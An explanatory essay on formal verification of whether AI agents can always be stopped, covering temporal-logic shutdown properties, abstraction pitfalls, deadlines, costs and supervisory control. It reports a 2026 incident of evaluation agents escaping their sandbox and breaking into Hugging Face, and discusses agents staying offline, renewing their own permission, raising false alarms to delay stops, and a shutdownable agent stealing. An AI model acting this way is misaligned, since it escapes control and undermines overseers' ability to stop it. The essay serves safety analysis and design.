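Adding detail to a simplified model can change a result from "true" to "unknown". Suppose the machine can reconnect only by cable after some faults and only by radio after others. If the modeller merges all the disconnected states into one state, Disconnected, and all the connected states into another, Linked, there is a must-step from Disconnected to Linked, because every disconnected state can reconnect. If she then splits Linked into "linked by cable" and "linked by radio", neither step from Disconnected is a must-step, because some of the real disconnected states can reconnect only by cable and the rest only by radio.

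One remedy is to allow must-steps that lead to a set of states. Every disconnected state can reach one of the two kinds of link, and the operator can stop the agent from either, so the proof works again. Onderka and Ratschan suspect that the complexity of such remedies is one reason few tools use three-valued methods.

Most automatic tools instead use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. They start with a coarse over-approximation, and when the checker reports a counterexample that the real system can't follow, they split some of the merged states and try again. This doesn't work for AG EF off, because the coarse model may satisfy the formula when the real system doesn't. The checker then reports no counterexample, so the tool doesn't split any states.

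Onderka and Ratschan avoid the need for two kinds of step by building a model in which every step is a must-step. Their tool, machine-check, runs the system forward with some input bits left unknown and fills in a bit only when the answer depends on it.

They illustrate the danger with an aircraft's landing gear. If the controller loses power in flight and restarts while the pilot's lever is set to "retracted", it enters states from which it can never extend the gear again unless someone switches it off and on. The formula AG EF extended detects this. They call it a recovery property, meaning the system can always get back to a certain condition.

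A real program had a milder version of the same fault. It ran on a small microcontroller and calibrated an oscillator by trying the bits of an 8-bit output one at a time. Onderka and Ratschan had used it in a physical device, and expected it to always be able to return to its starting point with an output of zero. In less than 20 seconds, machine-check found that it couldn't. The program never wrote the corrected value of the last bit to the output, so after the first calibration that bit was always 1 when the program returned to its starting point. Onderka and Ratschan doubt that anyone would have noticed without formal verification, unless the slightly degraded output had caused a problem.

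They then added irrelevant inputs until the program had more than 2⁸⁰ reachable states. The tool still found the fault in under a minute, using a simplified model with 17,333 states. This is good evidence that a checker can decide formulas like AG EF off for real machine code without giving up soundness, though the program was only 61 instruction words long.

### From a verified design to a working system

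A system built from a verified design can also lose the possibility of being stopped. The design usually allows some behavior that the finished system need not have, and if engineers leave some of it out, they may remove steps on the only path to a stop.

Suppose a designer proves AG EF off for the console example without Stray, and a security team later closes the network port that the machine uses to reconnect. Every proof that the system never does something forbidden still holds, but AG EF off now fails because the machine can no longer get from Unlinked to off.

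A designer can prevent this by stating which steps the implementation has to keep. Modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen introduced in *A modal process logic* (1988), have one set of required steps and another of allowed steps. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the benefit with a measurement system. One specification describes a system that answers each request by polling a sensor and reporting the value. Another describes a system that logs every value it polls. If each specification has only one kind of step, no system can match both exactly, because the first has no logging and the second has no requests. A single system can satisfy both if the first allows logging and the second allows requests, without requiring them.

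An implementation refines such a specification if engineers can match its states to those of the specification so that the labels agree, the implementation has every required step, and the specification allows every step the implementation has. Matching steps must lead to matching states. Antonik and colleagues point out that one valid implementation keeps only the required steps. If the designer has marked every step as merely allowed, an implementation can therefore omit the stop and still satisfy the specification.

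In the console example without Stray, only the steps from Linked to Stopped and from Unlinked to Linked need to be required. Every state of an implementation that matches Linked then has a step to an off state, and every state that matches Unlinked has a step to one that matches Linked. The other five steps can be optional, as long as every state still has at least one step. In general, it is enough to require one step from each reachable state that isn't off, leading to a state one step closer to a stop. Someone checking a proof of success by its distances would follow these same steps.

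A required step is the counterpart of a must-step, but it specifies what engineers have to build rather than recording what the real system can already do.

### Matching in both directions

Bisimulation is a stricter condition that preserves AG EF off without anyone having to decide which steps matter. It pairs states that have the same labels. If either state in a pair can take a step, the other must be able to take a step so that the two resulting states are also paired. The starting states must be paired too.

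If one of two bisimilar systems has a path to an off state, the other can follow it step by step to a matching state, which is also off. EF off therefore has the same value in matching states. Every reachable state of either system matches a reachable state of the other, so AG EF off has the same value in both systems. The same is true of every CTL formula. Onderka and Ratschan use a similar two-way match in their soundness proof. Their version allows unknown labels in the simplified model and guarantees that any definite answer about that model is correct for the more detailed one.

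Two separate one-way matches don't guarantee that two models agree on AG EF off. The version without Stray can imitate the version with it by using Unlinked in place of Stray, since an agent in Stray stays there forever and Unlinked also has a step to itself. The version with Stray can imitate the other by never entering Stray. Each can therefore imitate every run of the other, but AG EF off is true only of the version without Stray. Bisimulation rules this out because Stray would also have to match the step Unlinked takes when the connection comes back, and Stray has no such step.

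Some merges satisfy the stricter condition. For example, if the work could end up on either of two machines that the console doesn't reach, and would then stay there, a modeller could safely merge the two resulting states.

Bisimulation is usually too strict a requirement for a real AI system and its surroundings. The model would have to match every step that affects the labels exactly, including what a language model might do next. Must-steps are more practical, because the modeller can overestimate what the agent might do as long as the steps towards the stop exist in the real system.

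### Treating the agent as capable of anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) take this kind of exaggeration to its limit. They prove a guarantee about an agent's framework, the software that receives the AI's output and carries out its actions. The proof allows the AI to choose any action whose type is on a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is or what it is trying to do.

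They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, with an interface of four action types. The framework may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified code to Python.

The theorem relates the implementation to an abstract model that satisfies the policy whatever actions the AI chooses. The two start in matching states. For every step the implementation takes, the model has a matching step for the same action, and if the model's step satisfies the policy, so does the implementation's. By induction, every step of every run of the implementation satisfies the policy.

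The proof holds for a deployed agent only if every external effect the agent can produce passes through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The proof would not cover an agent that could open its own network connection or exploit a bug in the operating system, so they recommend adding a sandbox. They also warn that if the interface offers a general-purpose command shell, the guarantee is only as good as the limits on the shell.

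A theorem of this form can't establish that a stop is reachable, because it only shows that every step of the implementation has a counterpart in the model, not the reverse. If someone removes the stop button from the implementation, all its remaining steps still have counterparts in the model. Moon and Varshney assume that the implementation has some step for every action in every state, but that step may be a rejection. A framework that rejected everything, including a request to stop, would therefore satisfy the theorem.

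The method could still prove part of what an operator needs. A designer could add the rule "once the framework has recorded a stop command, it lets no further effects through" to the policy, because the rule is a claim about every run. The framework would then enforce the stop even if the agent ignored it. The designer would need a separate proof that the operator can always get the command to the framework.

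A designer who treats the agent as arbitrary when checking AG EF off itself must not count paths to a stop that depend on the agent's cooperation. She can avoid counting them by treating none of the agent's steps as must-steps. If only the agent can restore the connection, the answer then changes from "true" to "unknown", because the proof no longer relies on the agent's help.

### Proofs that are true by construction

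A proof can also succeed because any program would satisfy the specification. Moon and Varshney had to guard against this because they used language models to write their specifications and proofs. They mainly do this by hiding the implementation from the language model when it writes the policy, so that it can't just describe what the program already does. Each specification also has to pass three checks. It must be valid Dafny code, and the proof must fail both when a script empties out key parts of the code and when a language model inserts a plausible error.

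One specification passed all three checks even though one of its rules restricted nothing. The specification was for an agent that retrieved documents, and Moon and Varshney had turned off the main safeguard for comparison. Their policy template had a place to record tool calls but none for documents, so the language model left the record of tool calls empty in every state. The rule "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing limited which documents the agent could read. With the safeguard on, the language model recorded the documents as tool calls, and the rule did restrict them. Moon and Varshney conclude that they need a further check that each safety claim is about something that can happen.

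When a proof of AG EF off is empty, the usual reason is that the modeller drew a step to Stopped from every state. She may have done this simply because she believes that someone could always pull the plug, and at least one published filter for AI agents relies on much the same assumption for its safe stop. These steps make AG EX off true, and therefore AG EF off, whatever else the model contains, so the checker has only confirmed that she drew them.

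A designer can test for this by removing the things a real stop depends on, one at a time, and rerunning the check after each removal. For a console, these include its power, the network, the operator's permission to give the command, and the operator herself. To remove one, the designer deletes every step that needs it and any step that would restore it. The table shows whether AG EF off holds for three models, all of which satisfy it when nothing is missing. In the last model, a technician beside the machine can also cut its power.

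| Removed | A stop drawn from every state | Console only | Console and technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the console | true | false | true |
| Network | true | false | true |
| Operator's permission | true | false | true |
| Operator | true | false | true |
| Operator and technician | true | false | false |

If the formula stays true after one removal, the system may have a good backup, as it does with the technician. But an intervention state is one in which a human stop has taken effect, so the formula should always fail once no people are left to stop the agent. If it doesn't, the modeller has either drawn the stop without saying who performs it or labelled states "off" that the system can reach by itself.

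To run the test, the modeller also has to state what each stop depends on. If the model leaves out the network, she has to add it before she can remove it for the test.

When a removal makes the formula false, the designer should ask whether the same loss could happen while the system is running. The console-only design needs the network, and its model assumes that the connection can always come back, but a real cable can be cut permanently. If the designer adds a state for a permanently broken cable, with a step into it from Linked, the console-only design has a trap and AG EF off is false. The design with the technician still satisfies the formula, as long as she can reach the machine's power switch.

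## Can the stop be reached in time?

The formula AG EF off sets no deadline. It would be true even if the connection to an agent took a year to come back, because the operator could still stop the agent eventually. To rule out long delays, a designer has to add a numerical time limit to the formula.

### Counting steps

EF≤k off means that some path from the current state reaches an off state within k steps. Allen Emerson and colleagues added limits like this to CTL around 1990. A model checker can check EF≤k off by stopping its backward search for EF off after k rounds.

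In the console example without Stray, AG EF≤2 off is true, because no state is more than two steps from a stop. AG EF≤1 off is false, because no single step leads from Unlinked to Stopped.

If AG EF off holds in a finite model, the shortest path from any reachable state to a stop has fewer steps than the model has states. For a model with a billion states, that bound guarantees little. The checker can report a tighter bound, which is the number of the last round in which it added a reachable state while computing EF off.

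### The shortest route and the longest delay

EF≤2 off is a claim about the best route. At Unlinked, it means the operator can stop the agent in two steps if the connection comes back at once and she then presses stop. But the connection may also stay down for a thousand steps or forever.

AF≤k off is the corresponding claim about the worst route, that every path reaches an off state within k steps. In the console example, it is false at Linked and Unlinked for every k. This is not a concern at Linked, since the agent may keep working only because nobody wants to stop it. It matters at Unlinked because an operator who wants to stop the agent may have to wait indefinitely.

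The delay that matters to her lies between these two. It assumes that she does her best to stop the agent while everything else goes as badly as possible. The table gives all three delays in steps, assuming that a stop command takes effect before anything else can happen.

| State | Best route | Operator tries, everything else goes badly | Worst route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 1 | 1 | no limit |
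| Unlinked | 2 | no limit | no limit |
| Unlinked, with a power switch beside the machine | 1 | 1 | no limit |

Only the middle column shows how useful the power switch is. A designer can limit this delay by adding a maximum number of steps to the strategy operator of alternating-time temporal logic.

She can also add a deadline to the claim that every stop command is followed by a stop:

AG (asked → AF≤k off).

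The deadline turns the claim from a liveness property into a safety property, because a command followed by k steps without a stop disproves it. Engineers can therefore look for violations in logs from tests and ordinary operation. If the operator can also always give the command within j steps, then a stop is always possible within j + k steps.

### From steps to minutes

Limiting the number of steps doesn't limit the time they take, because one step may be a keystroke and another a twenty-minute reboot. An agent can also take thousands of steps while the operator reads one line of a log.

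Timed automata are the usual way to model real time. *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events* (Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian, 2021) uses a version with a finite set of locations and a finite set of clocks that all run at the same speed. Each step between locations has a condition on the clocks and may reset some of them to zero. Each location also has a condition that limits how long the system can stay there. The paper defines nonblocking in the usual way, with no time limit, so adding clocks to the model doesn't by itself add a deadline to the requirement.

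Rajeev Alur, Costas Courcoubetis and David Dill introduced timed CTL (TCTL) in 1990. Its formulas look like those of bounded CTL, but the numbers refer to time, so AG EF≤10 off can mean that a stop is always possible within ten minutes.

Suppose the connection drops just as the agent starts something that will cause harm after 10 minutes. Relinking takes 20 minutes, and stopping the agent then takes 1 more. AG EF off is true, but the earliest possible stop comes 11 minutes after the harm. In a timed automaton, a clock y can measure how many minutes the connection has been down, and the shortest time to a stop is then 21 − y minutes. EF≤10 off is therefore false for the first 11 minutes of every disconnection and true after that, so AG EF≤10 off is false.

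### Giving the deadline a probability

A limit that has to hold in every case may be impossible to meet, since any network can fail for longer than expected. Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson's probabilistic CTL (PCTL) allows for this. The formula

P≥0.99 [F≤10 off]

means that with probability at least 0.99, the system is off within ten steps. If each step of the model lasts a minute, this becomes "with probability at least 0.99 within ten minutes".

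Suppose that the connection is down and comes back with probability 0.1 in each minute. The operator wants to stop the agent, and needs one more minute to do so once she is connected. To meet the deadline, the connection has to come back within nine minutes, and the probability of this is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61.

The formula is therefore false at Unlinked, even though a stop is possible within two minutes. She would have to allow 45 minutes for the probability of a stop to reach 0.99. For it to reach 0.99 within ten minutes, the connection would need a chance of just over 0.4 of coming back each minute.

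These figures assume that a failure in one minute doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. But a cut cable fails in every minute until someone repairs it, and an agent that keeps itself offline may do so indefinitely. In either case the true probability could be far below 0.61. The figures also assume that the operator is trying to stop the agent.

### Deadlines in supervisory control

Control engineers have added deadlines to nonblocking, their counterpart of AG EF off. In *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) call a system quantitatively nonblocking with bound N if every reachable state has a path to a marked state and every such path first reaches one within N steps.

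Zhang and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that moves between six zones and should always reach one of two service areas within three steps. From zone 3 it can reach either service area in one step. But an ordinary nonblocking supervisor doesn't meet the requirement, because the vehicle may go back and forth between zones 3 and 4 any number of times. They chose to apply the limit to every route because a supervisor can't make the vehicle take one route out of zone 3 if it can't disable the others.

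Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*, measure the bound in clock ticks instead of steps. Their bound also applies to the worst route, and different groups of marked states can have different limits. In their version of the example, a tick is two minutes, and the vehicle must be able to reach a service area within 5 ticks and its charger within 9. An ordinary nonblocking supervisor fails again, this time because the vehicle may wait in zone 3. The paper also rules out models in which the system can go round a loop without any time passing, because an agent in such a model could do unlimited work between two ticks and never meet its deadline.

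If a designer marks the off states, both properties are much too strong for shutdown. They become AG AF≤N off, which requires somebody to stop the agent again and again, with at most N steps or ticks of work in between. Any useful agent will violate this requirement.

It would be more useful to mark the states in which a stop command would take effect or the agent is already off. The bound then limits how long the operator can be without a working stop button. For the console, the marked states would be Linked and Stopped. No bound holds as long as the connection can drop, because Unlinked has a transition back to itself and the system can stay there forever. If the supervisor can't prevent the connection from dropping, it can't meet any bound unless the designer changes the plant.

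If an agent must be stopped repeatedly but the time between stops has no limit, there may be no least restrictive supervisor. Limiting that time to a fixed bound N removes this problem. Both papers prove that if two sets of behavior satisfy the bound, their union does too, so a least restrictive supervisor exists whenever any supervisor can meet the bound.

The algorithm in the 2024 paper attaches a counter to each state and removes any step that would take the counter past the limit. It alternates this with the usual deletions for uncontrollable events until nothing changes. Imposing the limit once and then running the standard algorithm isn't enough, because the standard algorithm may delete a marked state and so lengthen the route to the next one.

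### A time budget

For a stop to come in time, four delays have to fit into the time before harm occurs:

detection + decision + transmission + halting < time to harm.

Detection lasts until somebody notices the trouble, and decision lasts until that person chooses to stop the system. Transmission is the time the command takes to arrive, including any wait for a connection, and halting is the time the system then takes to stop. A timed version of AG EF off usually covers only transmission and halting, because most models don't represent what the operator knows.

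In the relinking example, transmission takes 20 minutes and halting takes 1, so the stop would come too late even if the operator noticed the trouble and decided at once. A power switch that worked in a minute would leave her 9 minutes for detection and decision. Whether that is enough depends on her monitoring and procedures, which a model checker can't assess unless the designer includes them in the model.

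The time to harm starts when the harmful course of events begins, not when someone notices it. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, a bus is heading for a pedestrian and will hit him at time 2. He needs the first unit of time to realise this, which leaves him 1 unit in which to jump. The model marks only the state in which he jumps before the bus passes. A designer can do the same for an AI system by marking only stops that come before a deadline. An ordinary nonblocking check will then detect a stop that comes too late.

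A designer who can't guarantee a maximum for each delay can give each one a time limit and a probability of exceeding it. If each of the four delays exceeds its limit at most 1% of the time, all four stay within their limits at least 96% of the time, whether or not the failures are related. That figure rises to 99% if each delay exceeds its limit at most 0.25% of the time. An extremely reliable stop button therefore doesn't help much if detection fails one time in ten.

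### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities got out of their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research published a separate investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two reports give the following dates, in UTC.

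| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert about earlier activity, on-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required | OpenAI |
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first of the agents in the investigators' data start running | METR |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | OpenAI |
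| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment | METR |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | METR |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active runs | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and blocks new runs of the evaluation | OpenAI |
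| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work that uses the main model's family | OpenAI |

The agents took just over three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's internal data. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came more than eight days after that, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. Detection took several times as long as the agents needed to reach the data, so a faster stop mechanism would have made no difference to the break-in unless somebody had used it earlier.

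OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents with disallowed internet access. On 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had some of the evidence and judged that they didn't need to stop, so the problem lay in their decisions as well as in detection.

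Neither report establishes that people could have stopped the agents at every point. Staff ended runs on 19 July, so a stop worked then, but this doesn't show that it would have worked on every earlier day. The sudden end of many runs on 12 July is even weaker evidence. METR thinks an external process probably killed those agents but doesn't know what it was, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the investigation.

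OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. With a day's warning, an hour would have been fast enough in July, but it would be too slow for a system that can do its damage in ten minutes.

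### Systems that stop unless someone renews permission

Some machines stop unless a person keeps acting. The dead man's switch on a train, for example, applies the brakes if the driver lets go. A designer can similarly let an AI agent run for only N minutes at a time. If no person renews the permission before it runs out, a timer outside the agent's control halts the agent.

This replaces "can be stopped" with "will stop unless renewed". If "renewed" labels the states in which a person has just renewed the permission, and "halted" those in which the agent is no longer running, the new requirement is roughly

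AG AF≤N (renewed ∨ halted),

with a little extra time for the halt itself. On every path, within N minutes, either somebody renews the permission or the agent halts.

Because the formula contains no existential path quantifier (E), a linear-time tool can check it, and a proof on an over-approximation holds for the real system, provided that time passes and the timer works in that system. A monitor can also detect a violation by checking whether the agent is still running after its permission has expired.

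A lost connection now leads to a stop instead of preventing one. In the console example, the operator can't renew the permission while the agent is in Unlinked, so the agent halts there within N minutes. But Stray is still a trap unless every machine the agent can move its work to enforces the timer, because the work continues without permission on any machine that doesn't.

The designer must also ensure that only people can renew the agent's permission. If the agent can renew its own permission and the model labels the result "renewed", the formula is true even of an agent that runs forever. "Only a person renews" is a separate safety property, and its proof is only as good as the protection of the password or key that renewal requires.

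An ordinary supervisor can't provide a default stop, because it can forbid events but can't make them happen. Control engineers therefore use forcible events, which a controller can make happen before the clock advances. In the bus example, the jump is forcible, so the controller can make it happen before time 2. For an agent, the halt would have to be forcible when the permission runs out.

A halt that follows an expired permission should have its own label, such as "expired", because no human stop has taken effect. If the designer labels it "off", AG EF off remains true even after she removes every person from the model. She may want that from a default stop, but the formula then no longer shows that people can give a stop command.

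Each permission has to expire early enough for the agent to halt before it causes harm. If a permission lasts N minutes and trouble starts just after a renewal, the agent can continue for almost N minutes plus the time it takes to halt. If harm occurs 10 minutes after trouble starts and halting takes 1 minute, N has to be less than 9, so somebody has to renew the permission more than 160 times a day. People who renew that often are likely to stop looking at what they approve, or to write a script that approves it for them.

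A default stop doesn't have to wait for a connection, and it works even if the operator has fallen asleep. But someone still has to detect the problem, because an operator who hasn't noticed anything wrong will renew the permission to run. The staff who judged on 27 June that they didn't need to stop the evaluation would probably have renewed its permission if prompted, unless renewing had required a closer look at what the agents were doing.

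OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes pausing the default only after a monitor raises an alert. Until then, the agents keep running. After an alert, a run should no longer continue just because the team is undecided, but people still have to carry out the pause. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if the people it alerts don't respond.

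## What does it cost to intervene?

The formula AG EF off can hold whether stopping costs nothing or bankrupts the company. To rule out ruinous stops, a designer can attach a cost to each step of the model and limit the total.

### Putting a price on each step

*Efficient Model-Checking of Weighted CTL with Upper-Bound Constraints*, by Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, uses transition systems in which each step has a whole-number weight of zero or more. The formula E(φ U≤c ψ) adds to E(φ U ψ) the condition that the weights on the path to the state where ψ is true add up to at most c. EF≤c off means that the operator can reach a stop with a total weight of at most c. If every step has weight 1, c is the maximum number of steps.

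Weights can represent anything that adds up along a path. In Jensen and colleagues' example, they are units of grass collected by a lawn mower that breaks if it holds more than six. The formula A(mow U≤6 dump) means that on every route the mower reaches the dump with at most six units, which is true because the most it collects on any route is exactly six. EF≤c off is weaker because it requires only one route that reaches off with a total weight of at most c.

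EF≤c off also leaves out the cost of restarting the system, because the path ends at the stop. This cost can matter a great deal to an operator who isn't sure whether an alarm is real. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) models a printer that costs much less to wake from Suspend than to switch on from Off. A similar pause for an AI agent would reduce the cost of false alarms. The designer can also add the restart cost to the step that stops the agent.

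### What a checker can decide

Jensen and colleagues check a budget in polynomial time by computing, once for each state, the smallest budget that suffices to reach off, and comparing it with the budget given. They show that the more obvious method, keeping a copy of each state for every amount that might be left, needs 1,001 copies for a single-state model with a budget of 1,000, and each extra digit in the budget multiplies that number by about ten. Their logic has no negation and can't express AG, but a designer can label the states where EF≤c off is true "within_budget" and then check AG within_budget in the usual way.

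A budget needs only an upper limit. Logics that can also express an exact total are harder to check. *Counting CTL* (2012) cites a proof that checking one of them is complete for a complexity class that contains NP.

Some costs build up while the system waits, such as wages or lost sales. Weighted timed automata represent these by charging for the time spent in each location. An algorithm can find the cheapest way to reach a target in such a model (Bouyer, Colange and Markey, *Symbolic Optimal Reachability in Weighted Timed Automata*, 2016). According to *On Nonlinear Prices in Timed Automata* (2016), this problem is PSPACE-complete if the cost rises in proportion to the waiting time, and undecidable for the most general kinds of prices. Checking all of weighted CTL on these automata is undecidable even with proportional prices, but a designer can still compute the cheapest way to stop the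 system from a given starting situation, which may be all she needs.

### When reliance raises the price

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations. The staff gradually forget how to schedule them by hand, so stopping the system after d days of reliance costs d units. People would accept a cost of at most 50 units.

The model has a state for each day d, with a step to the next day that costs 0 and a step to Stopped that costs d. To keep the model finite, the designer can merge all the days after day 50 into one state, where stopping costs at least 51.

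| State | EF off | EF≤50 off |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to day 50 | true | true |
| Day 51 or later | true | false |

AG EF off is true every day, but EF≤50 off becomes false on day 51. AG EF≤50 off is false from the start because the system can reach day 51, so checking it would reveal the problem before the hospital came to rely on the system.

The budget quantifies "extremely costly" in the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control. It also matters because each day of reliance makes stopping only one unit more costly, so waiting one more day always looks harmless and the hospital may never notice a good moment to stop.

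A supervisor could keep AG EF≤50 off true by forbidding any action that would raise the cost of stopping above 50, such as dismissing the last person who can draw up a schedule by hand. If skills fade no matter what the hospital does, it needs a lower-cost way to stop, such as a second scheduling system ready to take over.

### Who sets the budget?

The number c comes from outside the model, and people may disagree about it. The company that sells the scheduling system might accept a loss of at most 20 units to stop it, while the patients might gladly accept 200. A proof for a budget of 200 doesn't mean that the company would stop the system. The designer should therefore use the budget of whoever decides whether to stop, or give the decision to someone with a larger one.

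A sensible cost limit also depends on what the stop would prevent. Fifty units is too much for correcting an untidy schedule but very little for saving a life. The designer can set a higher limit for serious cases with a formula such as AG (grave → EF≤500 off), where "grave" labels the states in which lives are at risk.

Money, lives and lost service may not belong on one scale. Adding them up requires an exchange rate, and a checker would then accept a stop that saved money but harmed patients if the total was low enough. The alternative is to give each its own limit, but all the limits must then hold on the same path, as the following two ways of stopping the scheduling system show.

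| Way of stopping | Money | Cancelled operations |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off today | 10 | 60 |
| Train staff for a month, then switch it off | 60 | 10 |

If the limit is 50 for each, one stop stays within the money budget and another stays within the limit on cancellations. Separate formulas for the two limits would both be true, even though no stop meets both. Deadlines raise the same problem, since the cheap stop may be slow and the fast one expensive.

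A checker can test several limits on one path by adding a counter for each cost to a finite model. Costs are never negative, so it can abandon a path as soon as a counter passes its limit. But Kaufmann, Jensen and Nielsen (2017), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Non-Negative Multi-Weighted Games with Temporal Objectives*, show that checking full CTL with three weights is undecidable, and three is the number a designer would need for money, lives and service. *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs* (2015) shows that checking a version of LTL with several separate costs is PSPACE-complete, the same as for ordinary LTL, but a linear-time formula can't express that a stop remains possible.

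### Ten agents and one operator

Human attention is also limited. Suppose one operator watches ten agents and can handle three alarms an hour. For each alarm, she finds out what is wrong and either stops the agent or lets it carry on. If a designer models each agent separately, AG EF off is true of all ten models, because in each model the operator has nothing else to do. Combining the models isn't enough to fix this, because in the combined model she could still stop all ten agents in ten quick steps.

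The problem shows up once the model includes a counter that starts each hour at 3 and falls by 1 whenever the operator handles an alarm. At 0, she can't stop another agent until the next hour. If the agents are interchangeable, a state needs to record only how many are running (0 to 10) and the value of the counter (0 to 3), which gives 11 × 4 = 44 states. If the step into a new hour has weight 1 and every other step has weight 0, the lowest total weight of any path to a state where all the agents are off is the number of new hours she has to wait for.

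| Agents running | Alarms she can still handle this hour | New hours needed to stop them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |

With those states labelled "all-off", AG EF all-off is true. But AG EF≤0 all-off is false, because it requires that she can always stop every agent within the current hour. The last row can arise when three false alarms have used up her hour. An agent could therefore delay a stop by raising false alarms, without touching the stop button.

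A switch that stops all ten agents at once would shorten the wait, because using it takes only as much attention as handling one alarm. After three false alarms, the operator would have to wait for only one new hour to begin, instead of four. She could avoid that wait by handling only two ordinary alarms an hour and saving the rest of her attention for the switch. But the switch would also stop agents that were working properly, interrupting their service. If alarms are frequent, more staff may be the better answer. If each agent raises one every two hours on average, five arrive each hour and the backlog grows by two.

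### Last-resort measures

Some ways of stopping an AI would be so destructive that people would consider them only in an emergency. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, is a preliminary examination of three such measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The three are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. In principle, someone could carry out these measures unilaterally and at short notice. None is certain to work, and all risk serious collateral damage.

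Adding one of these measures to the console example as a step from Stray to Stopped would make AG EF off true, even if the measure usually failed and left the system in Stray, because one successful path is enough. The proof would then depend on a stop that might do as much damage as the AI itself. Giving the step a realistic cost prevents this, because EF≤c off is false at Stray for any budget c smaller than the damage.

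### The cost of keeping the stop available

Keeping a stop available may cost something every day, in addition to the one-off cost of using it. EF≤c off covers only the cost of use, because it adds up the weights from the current state onwards. Suppose a hospital pays 1 unit a day for a standby team that keeps the cost of a stop at 5 units. EF≤50 off is then true every day, but after a year the hospital has spent 365 units on the team, possibly without ever using the stop. The team can still be worth paying for, but the designer has to weigh its cost separately from the cost of a stop.

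Keeping the stop available also reduces the work an agent can do. A supervisor that forbids an agent to disconnect prevents it from working offline. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only halting is perfectly safe but useless.

Thorstad argues that some proposed solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they give up a lot of performance for safety. His worked example is Thornley's (2025) proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. If a POST agent prefers one of two same-length trajectories, it reliably chooses that one, but it chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths. The idea is that such an agent won't give anything up to avoid being shut down.

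Thorstad considers a game in which an agent collects coins for two time steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects more coins. A POST agent presses it only some of the time, and its loss grows without limit as Thorstad adds coins that can be reached only in the longer game. But the loss is limited as a share of the total, because an agent that chooses each length half the time, and plays each as well as possible, still collects on average at least half as many coins as the best agent. With ten equally likely lengths, that guarantee falls to a tenth. Thorstad accepts that safety is worth some loss of performance, but he thinks a mistaken diagnosis of the danger can lead developers to give up performance unnecessarily.

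Thornley's best reply is that deployed agents won't face this kind of choice. A real agent might be shut down at any time whatever it does, so each option gives some chance of a life of any length. He proves that under some further conditions, a POST agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its choice affects its chances of living for each length of time. Such an agent doesn't choose at random, and it can still invest for the long term. In one example, it can earn $1 now or $3 later, with a 1% chance of shutdown before the later payment. If developers have trained it to value a dollar equally in short and long lives, it adds up the two outcomes for each option. Taking the money now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

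Thornley admits that such agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it steals, even though this cuts the user's expected gain from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to avoid illegal actions. This works only if somebody notices the theft and the damage is small enough to repair.

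*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about the size of the tax. The researchers fine-tuned four language models to choose at random between shutdown times and to work as well as possible in the time chosen. They reran the tests after finding that the order of the options had influenced some of their earlier results. The models scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for usefulness. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the training reduced the share of answers in which the models paid to influence their shutdown time by 5 to 20 percentage points.

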